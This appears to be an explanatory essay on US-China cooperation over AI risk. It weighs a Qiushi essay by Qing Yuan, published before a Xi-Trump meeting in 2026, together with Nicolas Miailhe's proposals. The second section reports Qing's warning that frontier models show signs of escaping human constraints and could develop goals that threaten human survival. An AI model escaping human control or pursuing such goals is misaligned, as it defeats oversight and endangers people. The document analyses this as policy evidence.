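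Shared dangers give rivals a reason to cooperate without trusting each other, as collisions at sea did in 1972. In *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (张, 2026), Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of AI Safety Connect, says the United States and China should set common limits on loss of control and malicious use of AI, starting with ways to detect and respond to incidents. He also accepts that if one side refuses limits, others have little reason to slow down alone. A shared fear of disease did not stop the Soviet Union from making anthrax, so a common danger encourages restraint only if each side thinks its own programme could cause it.

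### How worried is China?

On 16 November 2026, three days before Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay by Qing Yuan on the problems of governing AI. Qing Yuan writes that AI is speeding up military decisions and that an algorithm's mistake could quickly escalate a conflict. He or she also writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival.

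This is significant evidence because editors at a leading Party journal would be unlikely to print such a warning if the leadership objected. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, calls it the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative. The post adds that some readers may see the warning as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

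The essay is much weaker evidence of what China will do. The warning about survival takes up one sentence of a long text, and Qing commits Beijing to nothing and asks no one to slow down. Other official statements that autumn had a different emphasis. In September, China dismissed American "fearmongering" about AI, and The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) describes Beijing's more immediate fear as people using the technology to tear society apart. An essay in Qiushi can also serve a diplomatic purpose. Qing blames unnamed countries' export controls and exclusive clubs for destroying trust between the major powers, a familiar Chinese complaint about the United States.

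The essay's practical advice may matter more to negotiators than its warning. Qing says mistrust has blocked cooperation in areas including control of military AI, and would start cooperation with climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Most American experts want to start with nuclear weapons and military incidents. But Xi had already accepted human control of nuclear weapons in 2024, so Beijing probably does not insist on settling the easier subjects first.
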